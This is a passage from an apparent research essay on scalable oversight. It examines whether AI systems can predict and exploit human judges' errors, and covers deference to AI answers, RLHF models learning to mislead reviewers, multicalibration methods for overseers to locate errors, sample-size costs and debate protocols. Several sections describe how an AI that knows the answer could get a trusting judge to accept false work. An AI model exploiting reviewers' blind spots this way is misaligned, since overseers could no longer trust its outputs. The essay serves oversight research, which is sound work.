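| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |

In the medical comparison, the model identified the error in 80% of the 160 flawed answers and the clinician in 34%. Even if the model identified every error the clinician did, it identified errors that the clinician missed in at least 46% of the flawed answers, or about 74.

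This overstates the models' advantage over a real panel of reviewers. The clinician worked alone, while the correct labels came from several clinicians, and the researchers had deliberately picked questions that produced errors. For surgery, a majority vote of three clinicians did slightly better than the best model. But the strongest models in this experiment date from spring 2025, so current ones would probably find more.

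The third row is the most worrying for oversight because a reviewer who checks only whether the conclusion is right will accept these arguments. Neither models nor programmers were good at identifying the flaws. Experts also disagreed with one another about these cases, so some of the low scores may come from unclear labels.

None of these results shows that a model can identify which errors the reviewer will miss. A model can look for them by comparing its own answer with its prediction of the reviewer's, but this works only where its own answer is informative. The X-ray experiment by Alur and colleagues, described earlier, shows cases where the model's answer is not informative.

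Their groups of patients were *α-indistinguishable*, which means that in each group S, every model f in the class satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where Y is the true diagnosis and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. They then asked whether the physician's opinion, Ŷ, still carried information inside a group. They proved that if it does, a straight-line formula based only on that opinion beats every model in the class there. In squared error, its lead is at least 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α.

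Suppose half the patients in a group have a collapsed lung, and the physician is right about 80% of those who have it and 80% of those who don't. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the formula's squared error is lower than every model's by at least 0.09 − 2α. The formula's error is 0.16, and every model's is at least 0.25 − 2α.

In the experiment, physicians did no better than the algorithms on average, but their judgment helped in some groups of patients. If an AI limited to the same class of models flagged every patient on whom it disagreed with the physician, its flags in those groups would be close to random, and the physician would be right about most of the flagged patients. Alur and colleagues also found that physicians added substantial information even where several models agreed, so agreement among algorithms is weak evidence that the human is wrong.

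### Judges who defer to the AI

An AI needs a less detailed model of its judge if the judge tends to believe whatever the AI says. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studies how often people do this when they are trying to check an AI's answers.

Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing 399 conversations about factual questions from an influential 2022 experiment. They found that people did best when they exchanged no messages with the model. Those who answered correctly had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Bowman and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, had found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or models alone, which had looked like evidence that people can supervise a model by questioning it.

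They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Suppose a person knows the answers to half of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, and a model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person scores 62.5%. If the person accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, the pair scores 85%, though neither checks the other's answers. The number of messages is indirect evidence, since harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear in questions about long stories that participants had no time to read. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the strategy wouldn't have helped there, which would explain the difference.

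Their main experiment tested whether people could do better with time and a search engine. Each of the 106 participants, all freelancers in the UK, answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer by GPT-4, revised the probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the questions and wrong on 12. Half the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer.

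Participants who received the suggestions got 73% of the questions right and the others got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Agreeing with the AI every time would have scored 75%, and the participants did no better than that despite spending roughly 1,700 hours in total on research.

Research made them more confident in the AI's answer when it was right and, to a lesser extent, when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

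The participants' increased confidence in the wrong answers suggests that they gave too much weight to whatever supported the AI. People who weigh evidence correctly lose confidence in false claims on average, whatever they believed at the start. They might still become more confident in a particular wrong answer, since finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and that research exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never contradicts a right one. Confidence should rise from 75% to 81% when a search turns up nothing and fall to zero when it exposes an error, so average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to 57%. The study included only 12 wrong answers, though, so a few unusually misleading questions could have had a large effect.

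The research suggestions may have failed because most weren't useful. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers would lead a non-expert towards the truth, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. In an earlier experiment with 192 participants and a weaker model, the model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could question it were right 69% of the time. When people were shown an argument for each answer, they were right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from the model alone.

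Recchia and colleagues caution that these protocols were simple and the judges weren't experts. Their results also come from GPT-4 answering as accurately as it could. It presumably couldn't identify which of its answers were wrong, so it couldn't have exploited anyone's trust.

The consequences for an AI that does know are easy to derive. Let g(x) be the answer the AI gives. If the judge accepts it, H(x) = g(x), and so

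e(x) = g(x) ⊕ f(x)

The judge is wrong exactly when the AI's answer is wrong. If an AI knows f and wants the judge to accept a false answer, it only has to give one, provided the judge doesn't already know better. Predicting such a judge takes almost no computation.

Deference also makes the judge's record misleading. If an AI answers 99% of questions correctly and the judge always agrees with it, an audit will find that the judge is wrong 1% of the time. That error rate doesn't show what the judge would do if the AI began to give false answers, and the more reliable the AI has been, the more reason the judge has to trust it.

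### Does training for approval produce bad work that people accept?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* provides the most direct evidence of profit from human error. After training, people approved more of a model's programs, although the programs had hardly improved. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) also tested question answering. The judges had between 3 and 10 minutes for each item. After training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points, and the share of wrong programs by 18.3 points.

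Training made the wrong work more convincing. If the judges had approved a fixed share of wrong work at random, training would not have changed that share. If half of all programs are correct and judges approve 80% of those, then raising the approval rate for wrong programs by 18.3 points, from 30% to 48.3%, cuts the correct share of approved programs from 73% to 62%.

The experiment doesn't show that the models predicted anyone's mistakes. They may have drifted towards whatever earned approval, as the salesman in the used-car example learned to polish his cars without knowing anything about engines. Wen and colleagues found that a technique that detects deliberately planted deception in a model's internal activity did not detect this behaviour. That is consistent with the models having no plan to deceive, although the technique might have missed one.

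The later studies qualify the result in two ways. First, in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues found that people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers even though it had not been trained to win them over. Judges therefore accept a good deal of wrong work even from an AI that has not learned to exploit them, so an experiment has to measure the change from that starting point, as Wen and colleagues did. Second, the time limit matters. Careful reviewers with hours for each program would presumably catch more errors, but the participants in *Confirmation Bias* had 20 minutes and a search engine and did no better than if they had simply agreed with the AI. Extra time is not enough when the judge lacks the expertise to use it.

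### Are human errors regular and predictable?

Yudkowsky's claim that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable" combines three properties, and the evidence for each is different.

There is strong evidence that human errors follow patterns. Chess blunders depend heavily on the position, and participants in *Confirmation Bias* leaned towards the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Wen and colleagues' models could not have raised approval of wrong work so much if the human judges had erred at random.

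Some of these errors also have short descriptions. The one-line description "accepts the AI's answer unless they know better" probably covers many of the mistakes that non-experts make on hard questions. Chess errors need a larger description, but Maia-2 has only 23 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier language model. If other human errors can be captured by models of roughly that size, limits on computing power do little to protect a judge from a frontier AI, and the main obstacle is getting enough data about the judge.

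How well AI predicts human errors depends on who is judging what. Models predict chess players' moves from records of millions of games in which every mistake can be checked. No comparable record exists for experts who assess research, and on TASTE the models mostly failed. Those failures show only that the models tested, with the information and instructions they had, did not find a pattern in the experts' errors. A larger model might find one, and so might the same models after training on the judges' verdicts. A successful prediction is more conclusive, because any AI that can run the predictor can locate the same errors.

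Experts' errors may also not follow a predictable pattern. Two experts who read the same proposal often disagree, and some of that disagreement comes from a misread sentence or a different guess about the future. An AI may be unable to predict either. Nobody has yet tested this with expert judges, a large record of their verdicts and a later check of which verdicts were wrong. For now, the evidence supports Yudkowsky's view best for people who judge work beyond their own expertise, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to handle.

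## Can overseers find the exploitable errors first?

A test that locates a judge's errors is as useful for correcting them as for exploiting them. If an AI has learned from such a test that the judge approves too many flawed concurrent programs, an overseer can run the same test and send concurrent programs to a better reviewer. According to this *parity argument*, an overseer can locate and repair any error that an AI of class C can locate, given enough questions with known answers and a trustworthy tool about as powerful as the AI.

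The correction procedure that builds a multiaccurate predictor makes the argument precise. Once a full search of C finds nothing left to correct, the predictor p estimates the error rate in any group the AI could target to within α/τ, where τ is the group's share of all questions. The overseer then knows which groups to repair.

The argument covers only errors that an AI finds by reading questions. It doesn't cover bugs that an AI plants in its own code, or bad work that training rewards even though nothing has identified a weakness in the judge. It also assumes that the overseer has correct answers to compare with the judge's.

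### Where do the correct answers come from?

An AI that knows the right answers can find the judge's errors using only the judge's verdicts, which training already provides, but an overseer who doesn't know the answers has to spend resources to get them.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of questions. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify. Wei Dai, a reader of the paper, asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions have no source of correct answers to compare with the human ones.

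Irving gave two replies. The first is that overseers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on teams with more expertise and more time. If they also know the distribution μ, which he grants is hard, they can use those answers to learn something about ε. The second, which he admits "isn't amazing", is to set ε by what keeps the system competitive. Overseers would raise ε until the system stops making progress on its intended work, then lower it a little.

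Only the first reply involves measuring the judge's error rate. If experts recheck 1,000 random verdicts and find 50 errors, the error rate is probably between 4% and 6.5%. Tuning ε shows how much error the system can allow for while staying useful, which may have little to do with the judge's actual error rate. If the system stays useful only up to ε = 2% and the judge is wrong on 5% of questions, the guarantee doesn't apply, and tuning ε won't reveal this.

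Expert panels are the obvious stand-in for correct answers, but they make mistakes too. Let g(x) be the panel's verdict and e_g(x) its own error function. The overseer records an error whenever judge and panel disagree, so the record shows

H(x) ⊕ g(x) = e(x) ⊕ e_g(x)

The judge's recorded error is 0 on a yes-or-no question that the judge and the panel both get wrong. So if the panel shares the judge's blind spot, the record will show no errors on the questions the judge is worst at.

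*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which people's imperfect labels distort the measured accuracy of an AI judge. Its correction works if the labellers' error rates are known and their errors are independent of the judge's among items with the same right answer. Suppose half of all programs are flawed. The judge approves 90% of sound programs and 30% of flawed ones, while the panel approves 95% of sound programs and 10% of flawed ones. The table shows what the overseer would conclude about the judge's 30% approval rate for flawed programs.

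| Estimated share of flawed programs that the judge approves | Panel errs independently | Every flawed program that fools the panel also fools the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the panel's word | 33% | 26% |
| After the correction | 30% | 22% |

When the errors overlap, the correction takes the estimate further from the truth, because it removes a distortion that isn't there.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems, assumes that somebody could in theory know the quality of an AI's work. It proposes studying remedies such as weighting raters by confidence, pooling their answers, letting them discuss and giving them more time. Pooling removes noise but leaves shared mistakes in place. A different method of checking, such as running a program instead of reading it, is more promising. Where no such method exists, even experts may be a poor standard. The safety researchers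 in *TASTE* agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time before discussion.

### What does the search cost?

If the overseer does have correct answers for a sample of questions, the overseer can check p by looking for a test that selects a group with too many or too few errors compared with what p predicts. Each question gets the score e(x) − p(x), which is positive where the judge was wrong and negative where the judge was right. Finding a test that selects questions whose scores average above or below zero is the weak agnostic learning problem introduced earlier.

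Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that weak agnostic learning for C and multicalibration for C can each be used to do the other. The correction procedure can use any weak agnostic learner for C, even one that returns a rule outside C. Conversely, a method for building multicalibrated predictors for C can do weak agnostic learning if it is given arbitrary labels in place of the judge's errors. If some test in C correlates with the labels, the finished predictor must correlate with that test, because otherwise the test would identify a group on which the predictor is wrong. The predictor can then serve as the learned rule. Multicalibration is therefore at least as hard as weak agnostic learning, which theorists consider very hard, and for a class as rich as large neural networks, no feasible search is guaranteed to succeed.

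According to *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024), a search tool that detects only a small part of a large violation slows the procedure but doesn't weaken its final guarantee. A tool that misses violations smaller than 2α does weaken the guarantee, because those violations remain. Ye and Li point out that even when a search finds no more violations, multicalibration is guaranteed only over some class of tests, which may not cover the whole intended class.

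The overseer can look for these errors with ordinary regression. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) proved that predicting where a model will do badly is essentially the same task as finding a failure of multicalibration. Suppose a predictor p gives every program a 5% chance of being misjudged. This implies that p's average squared error is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. If the judge is wrong on 40% of concurrent programs, the squared error on those programs is actually 0.36. A regression trained to predict the squared error would detect this, and the difference between the two figures shows where p needs correcting. The method fails where p is 50%, because the squared error is then always 0.25, but repeating it with other measures of error catches those cases. In their experiments, the regression's advantage over the model's own estimate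 of its error grew with the size of the calibration failures.

The same difficulty limits what the AI can learn from the judge's record during training. But the overseer has to rule out every exploitable error, while the AI needs only one, which it may have learned about from text about people in general.

### How many labelled questions?

A sample of n questions measures the gap for one test to within about 1/√n, so reaching a tolerance of α takes about 1/α² questions. Covering every test in C at once takes roughly L times as many questions, where L is the natural logarithm of the number of tests, because the chance that a given test looks misleadingly good falls exponentially as the sample grows.

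In 2026, theorists settled how many labelled questions the stronger guarantees require. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that multicalibration takes about 1/α³ when the number of groups is moderate, compared with 1/α² for calibration without groups. The original 2017 algorithm needed about 1/α⁷ by the same measure, which adds up the gaps over all predicted values. At α = 0.01, 1/α³ is a million questions and 1/α⁷ is a hundred trillion. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, then found the rates for multiaccuracy with overall calibration, which the earlier sections showed is enough for many purposes. The table leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

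| Guarantee | Labelled questions | For a million tests at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | L/α² | 140,000 |
| Multiaccuracy and overall calibration, predictor may randomise | L/α² + 1/α^(5/2) | 240,000 |
| Multiaccuracy and overall calibration, predictor fixed | L/α² + L^(1/3)/α^(8/3) | 660,000 |
| Multicalibration | L/α² + 1/α³ | 1.1 million |

For a class as large as the set of possible settings of an AI, only the term L/α² matters. A neural network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power 16 billion possible settings, so L is about 11 billion. At α = 0.01, L/α² is about 1.1 × 10¹⁴. A reviewer who settled 200 questions every working day would need about 2 billion years to settle that many.

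Those labels would also give little protection. With a 5% error rate and α = 0.01, the selection bound still allows a 15% error rate in a group that makes up a tenth of the questions, and it sets no limit for a group that makes up a hundredth.

The rates in the table also assume that the overseer can go through the tests one by one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies overseers who can reach the class of tests only through a learning algorithm that returns the best-fitting test. This is closer to how people use neural networks. For large classes, the main term then grows by a factor of 1/α, which is 100 in this example.

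The real requirement is probably far smaller, partly because errors are rare. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) considers the medical records of people with a disease and asks whether some simple rule picks out a group that is over-represented among them. The overseer has the same problem, with misjudged questions in place of patients. If the judge's error rate is ε, a tolerance of α over all questions becomes a looser tolerance of α/ε among the misjudged ones. When unlabelled questions are plentiful, the overseer needs only about ε times as many labelled questions, which is a twentieth as many for a judge with a 5% error rate.

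The formula also allows for the worst possible distribution of questions. Bun and colleagues replace the size of the class with its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its tests can fit coin tosses on the questions that actually come up. Even a huge network may fit coin tosses poorly on a narrow range of questions. Their upper bound is still the square of their lower bound, so a problem with an upper bound of 10¹⁴ labels might need only 10⁷.

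Experience with large models supports this. Centaur, the model of human choices described earlier, has 70 billion parameters, yet about 10 million choices were enough to train it to predict the choices of people outside its training data. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) links such training to multicalibration. Correcting a violation of multicalibration lowers the squared error but makes the network larger. So if a larger network would predict hardly any better, few large violations can remain.

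All this makes weak spots easier to find, but an overseer also wants to know that none remain. If the judge is wrong on 40% of concurrent programs, rechecking 200 of them is enough to establish the problem. The astronomical figure applies to proving that no test in the class would reveal another weak spot, which no overseer will be able to do for a frontier AI.

### Does the tool have to be trustworthy?

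A tool powerful enough to search C is a powerful AI, perhaps a copy of the one under supervision. It might report weak spots that don't exist or omit real ones. The overseer can easily catch false reports by checking any named group against fresh labels, but omissions are harder to detect.

*Bias bounties* show how to use a tool that might make false reports. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a scheme in which anyone can submit a group on which a model does badly and a better model for that group. The organisers test the pair on held-out data, pay in proportion to the improvement and patch the original model. Requiring a better model screens out groups that are merely difficult, such as photographs of partly hidden faces in face recognition.

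The same scheme would work for a judge, except that each fix would be a better way of reviewing instead of a better model. Suppose the judge is wrong on 5% of questions, and the overseer accepts a fix only if it covers at least 1% of questions and lowers the error rate on them by at least 10 percentage points. Each accepted fix then removes errors on at least 0.1% of all questions, so the overseer will accept at most 50. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that the method can't find problems in data that nobody collected. An overseer who samples ordinary questions could therefore complete the process and still know nothing about the unusual ones an AI might produce.

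Competition can also discourage AI systems from staying silent. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies an overseer who must choose the more accurate of two models with help from two rival AI systems, one of which is honest. The overseer draws a sample of questions and asks both helpers for the correct answers and each model's answers. If the helpers disagree, the overseer checks one disputed item and then trusts the helper that was right about it. To choose to within 1%, an overseer working alone needs around 10,000 correct answers. With a single untrusted helper, a known method needs around 100 correct answers that the helper can't see. With two rival helpers, the overseer needs one correct answer.

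This would nearly remove the problem of labels if the conditions held. One helper has to be honest and know the correct answers. Two copies of the same AI might share a mistake or collude, and then they would never disagree. The overseer must also be able to settle any question the helpers dispute, which may be impossible for the hardest questions.

An overseer might instead ask an untrusted AI for a finished predictor and check it. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) shows that checking an untrusted learner's work can take much less data than learning from scratch, if the learner answers questions about it. Without such help, checking a predictor can be harder than building a new multicalibrated one. Okoroafor proved that, for some classes, nobody can efficiently estimate how far a given predictor is from multicalibrated, even approximately, unless a standard conjecture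 in complexity theory is false. Efficient estimation is possible for a stricter property, *swap multicalibration*, which lets the checker use a different test for each predicted value. A predictor that passes that check is also multicalibrated in the ordinary sense, but one that fails may still be multicalibrated.

### Repairing the judge

Once the overseer has found a weak spot, the simplest repair is a second review. In the example of a million programs, sending the concurrent and time-zone programs to a perfect second reviewer removed 32,000 of the 50,000 errors. If no better reviewer exists, the overseer can abstain, giving no approval and no training signal on those programs. Abstaining also removes the 32,000 errors, but it discards 68,000 correct verdicts, and the AI gets no feedback on two kinds of program that people may need.

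Another repair is to let an AI decide the cases people judge badly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, which raters marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI with a search engine was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

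They then gave people various kinds of AI help on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Showing the AI's verdict and reasoning made people less accurate when the verdict was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and didn't reduce their accuracy when it was wrong. Combining the AI's verdicts with those of people who had this evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

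Part of that last gain may come from practice, because the comparison is between later ratings and the first ones, and the raters were improving. In a comparison at a single point in time, evidence raised individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. In the final round, practised raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference by then, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did harm. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target". The answers they treated as correct also came from human raters, chosen for quality, so the study would not detect mistakes that those raters shared with the participants.

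A follow-up found a much smaller gain from combining human and AI judgments. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions about expert knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The AI alone scored 68.9% and the best combination scored 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored 77.8%. Confidence poorly predicted which questions those were, and it didn't predict them at all on the deception tasks.

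Those participants weren't experts, and the study used one AI. But Xu and colleagues also found that mistakes depended on the type of question. In one deception task, people noticed social manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats. This favours assigning questions by group instead of by confidence. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) takes this approach. It uses human opinion in the groups where it adds information, with the same method that Alur and colleagues applied to chest X-rays.

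### Why the search has to start again

A repair changes which errors remain, so a predictor of the old errors may not predict the new ones. If H′(x) is the verdict after the repair, the new error function is H′(x) ⊕ f(x). Suppose the second reviewer's verdict replaces the first judge's on the 100,000 concurrent and time-zone programs. The second reviewer wrongly approves 3,000 of the 5,000 programs written in an unfamiliar language, but catches every flaw in the rest. The overall error rate falls from 5% to 2.1%, but the error rate on those 5,000 programs is 60%, higher than in any group the overseer found before.

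The overseer can avoid this by requiring both reviewers to approve, which never creates a wrong approval but does reject more sound work. The correct answers remain valid after a repair, so the overseer only has to collect new verdicts. But reusing the same questions makes the search less reliable each time, because the overseer has already chosen corrections to fit them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues faced this problem even with a fixed judge, since each correction to p changes the groups that the next step has to check. They borrowed methods from data privacy that limit how much any one case can influence the result.

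No repair makes people impossible to predict, either. In an online discussion with Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, a reader pointed out that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, which a capable AI could predict like any other. The reader was arguing for letting the AI consult its own prediction of the committee. Bridgers and colleagues replied that people would still have to check whether the prediction was accurate. Overseers therefore need to search for a committee's errors in the same way as an individual's.

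If training continues after a repair, the AI changes too, moving towards whatever the new judge approves, and the distribution of questions changes with it. The limit of 50 fixes then no longer applies, because errors that were rare under the old distribution may become common under the new one.

Some methods keep a predictor multicalibrated while an adversary chooses the questions one at a time. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proved that the total error after T questions must in general grow as T^(2/3), which matches the best known algorithms. The average error then falls to α after about 1/α³ questions, the same rate as for a fixed distribution. But these methods need the correct answer to each question before they predict the next. In software, a bug that shows up in use sometimes reveals the correct answer, but a wrong judgment about whether an AI is safe may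 go unnoticed until it has done harm.

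## Can a debate tolerate human errors in unknown places?

No overseer can find every weak spot in a judge, so some researchers look for ways to reach the right result even when some verdicts are wrong and nobody knows which. Most of this work builds on *AI debate*, a training method proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) for questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner.

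In one example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A full answer would compare every destination on every point that matters, but the judge only has to settle the point the debate ended on. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say only experiments can show where this holds. Experiments cited by *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) give the claim some support. Judges were less accurate when a single AI argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, than when two AIs debated.

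### One verdict in place of a million

Suppose someone wants to know how many prime numbers there are below 1,000,000. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 splits a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, then for any question that debate can efficiently decide, the judge only needs to read a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The paper estimates this at about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. It leaves open how the number changes when the debate also needs human value judgments.

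Theorists model such a debate as a shortcut for a large computation M, which puts many questions to a human oracle H and combines the answers. Running M in full would take far too much human time. The method is safe if running M in full with a fallible human would give a safe answer and debate reaches that same answer.

The first claim can fail even when the second holds. Suppose M counts the primes below 100 by asking the judge about each number, and the judge wrongly believes that 91 (7 × 13) is prime. There are 25 primes below 100, but M would return 26. In the debate, Alice can claim 26, assign the extra prime to whichever half contains 91 at every split, and win when the judge considers 91. If she honestly claims 25, Bob can steer the debate to 91 and beat her, so the debate produces the same wrong answer as M.

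Longer computations give a dishonest debater more human errors to exploit. If a judge gets 0.1% of steps wrong, they will misjudge about ten steps in a computation of 10,000, and when every step matters, the debater needs only one of them. Later protocols still depend on human judgment. Even *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which uses probability estimates in the earlier rounds, queries the human oracle in the last one.

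### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Irving suggested a repair in May 2025. He starts with a computation that would be safe if the judge made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but is unsafe with a real judge. One could try to redesign the computation so that it avoids the judge's mistakes by asking different questions, but he considers this a lot to ask. He assumes instead that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from μ, and he changes the rules of the debate. Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it, with two additional rules:

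- Bob names a set R of questions that makes up at most a share ε of μ.
- Whenever the debate puts a question from R to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

If neither debater has computing limits, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement survives every such rewriting.

A false statement then always loses. The judge's real errors make up at most a share ε of μ, so Bob could name exactly those questions and correct the judge's answers. An argument that holds under every rewriting also holds under this one, so its conclusion is the one an error-free judge would have reached.

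Suppose that μ is uniform over 1,000 questions of the form "is this clinical trial sound?" and that ε is 1%, so Bob can reverse ten answers. Alice claims that a drug works. If her argument rests on one trial, Bob reverses the answer for that trial and wins. If it rests on a majority of 25 trials being sound, she needs 13. Bob can reverse ten, so she wins only if the judge accepts at least 23. If fewer than 13 trials are sound, a judge who makes at most ten mistakes accepts at most 22, and Alice correctly loses.

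The drawback is that true statements can lose as well. Even if all 25 trials are sound, the judge might wrongly reject ten, and Bob could then overturn the result by rewriting three more. A true argument is certain to win only if it can withstand the judge's errors and Bob's rewriting together, up to a total of 2ε. In this example, that would take 41 sound trials. An overseer therefore can't conclude from Alice's defeat that her statement is false, but could hold a second debate on the opposite statement and treat the matter as unsettled if Alice loses both.

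### What can a critic with limited computing power name?

Real debaters can't name arbitrary sets of questions. Irving notes that if both debaters are limited to small circuits, for example, the protocol can account only for sets with an efficient description. He expects that a useful result would still hold, but he isn't confident and gives no proof.

The earlier theory of locatable errors suggests that a bounded Bob may need an allowance larger than the judge's error rate, though this is an inference that nobody has proved for debate. Suppose the judge reviews a million programs and wrongly approves 50,000 of them, or 5%. An unbounded Bob could name exactly those 50,000. A bounded Bob can name only groups that some test in C picks out, such as concurrent programs. That group alone uses up a 5% allowance, although it contains only 20,000 of the errors. To cover the time-zone programs as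 well, he needs an allowance of 10%, twice the judge's error rate. An overseer who sets ε to the judge's measured error rate would therefore give a bounded Bob too small an allowance.

The other 18,000 errors are scattered among 900,000 programs, and Bob can't name them without rejecting nearly everything. But if Alice is limited to the same tests, she can't pick them out either, except in very small groups. To both debaters they look like random noise at a rate of 2%, which a well-designed computation can withstand if it includes enough questions. On this account, redundancy handles the errors that remain after Bob vetoes the ones C can locate.

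The division of labour fails if Alice knows something that Bob can't work out. As in the cube-root example, she could build questions that she knows the judge will get wrong, and Bob couldn't identify them. It also fails if Alice is more capable than Bob, which is why debate normally uses two copies of the same system.

### Which questions set the limit?

We have taken μ as given so far. Irving points out that it could mean at least two very different things: the *natural* distribution of questions people normally receive, or the *induced* distribution of questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. Trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions that rarely come up otherwise.

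Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of natural questions, and after training, 90% of the questions in debates come from that 1%. The judge is then wrong at least 90% of the time. If the errors had looked random to C, the reweighting bound could have kept the error rate near 10% at a tolerance of 0.001. It gives no such guarantee when the errors fill a region that C can recognise.

The effect of Bob's allowance then depends heavily on which distribution it is measured over. If he can reject 1% of induced questions, he can reject only a small part of the region, and most of the errors stand. If he can reject 1% of natural questions, he can reject the whole region. False statements then lose again, but so does every true statement that depends on those questions. Questions that people never normally ask have no weight in the natural distribution, so Bob could reject them without using any of his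 allowance. A debate about whether a new kind of AI system is safe might consist mostly of such questions.

An overseer could instead assume that the judge is wrong on at most 1% of induced questions and measure Bob's allowance the same way. One practical advantage is that overseers can always observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural one. But the assumption is much stronger, because it concerns questions chosen by systems that gain from the judge's mistakes, and it may become false whenever further training changes what they ask. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) depends on an assumption of this kind, that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough over the relevant distribution of questions.

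*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* goes further in a related setting, where a person checks a single AI's claims. Its guarantees require two limits in every round, one on how often a check passes a false claim and one on how often the person carries out the check wrongly. The first limit has to hold after every possible conversation, because the AI's answers can steer what the person asks next. That would deal with steering, but the limits have to be established for each application, and a judge with a blind spot that the AI can reach would not meet them.

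### A frozen copy of the critic

Even when everyone agrees on μ, Bob has to commit to his set R before the debate, and a list of that many questions is far too long to write down. Irving proposes to let a copy of Bob stand in for the list:

1. The overseer poses a question x.
2. The overseer saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff.
3. To find out whether R contains some question y, anyone can ask Cliff whether to reject y. Cliff starts afresh from the snapshot each time, so his answer can't depend on what others have asked him.
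4. The overseer draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
5. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

The check in the fourth step is easy to run because it needs neither correct answers nor human time. Out of 10,000 questions, Cliff will reject about 100, give or take 10, if his rejection rate is 1%, and about 200 if it is 2%. Alice and Bob come after the snapshot, so they can know in advance what Cliff will do.

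Cliff has to decide which answers to distrust before Alice presents her argument. In a debate about a drug, he would have to work out in advance which of the many trials she might cite are suspect, without using anything that comes out later. Irving considers building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves from the main question to narrower ones, but doesn't know how. Two branches of an argument may depend on the same question. If Bob distrusts a laboratory whose results appear in both, the overseer can't simply give each branch its own share of the allowance, and Cliff must treat the laboratory the same way in both.

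### The halting-oracle objection

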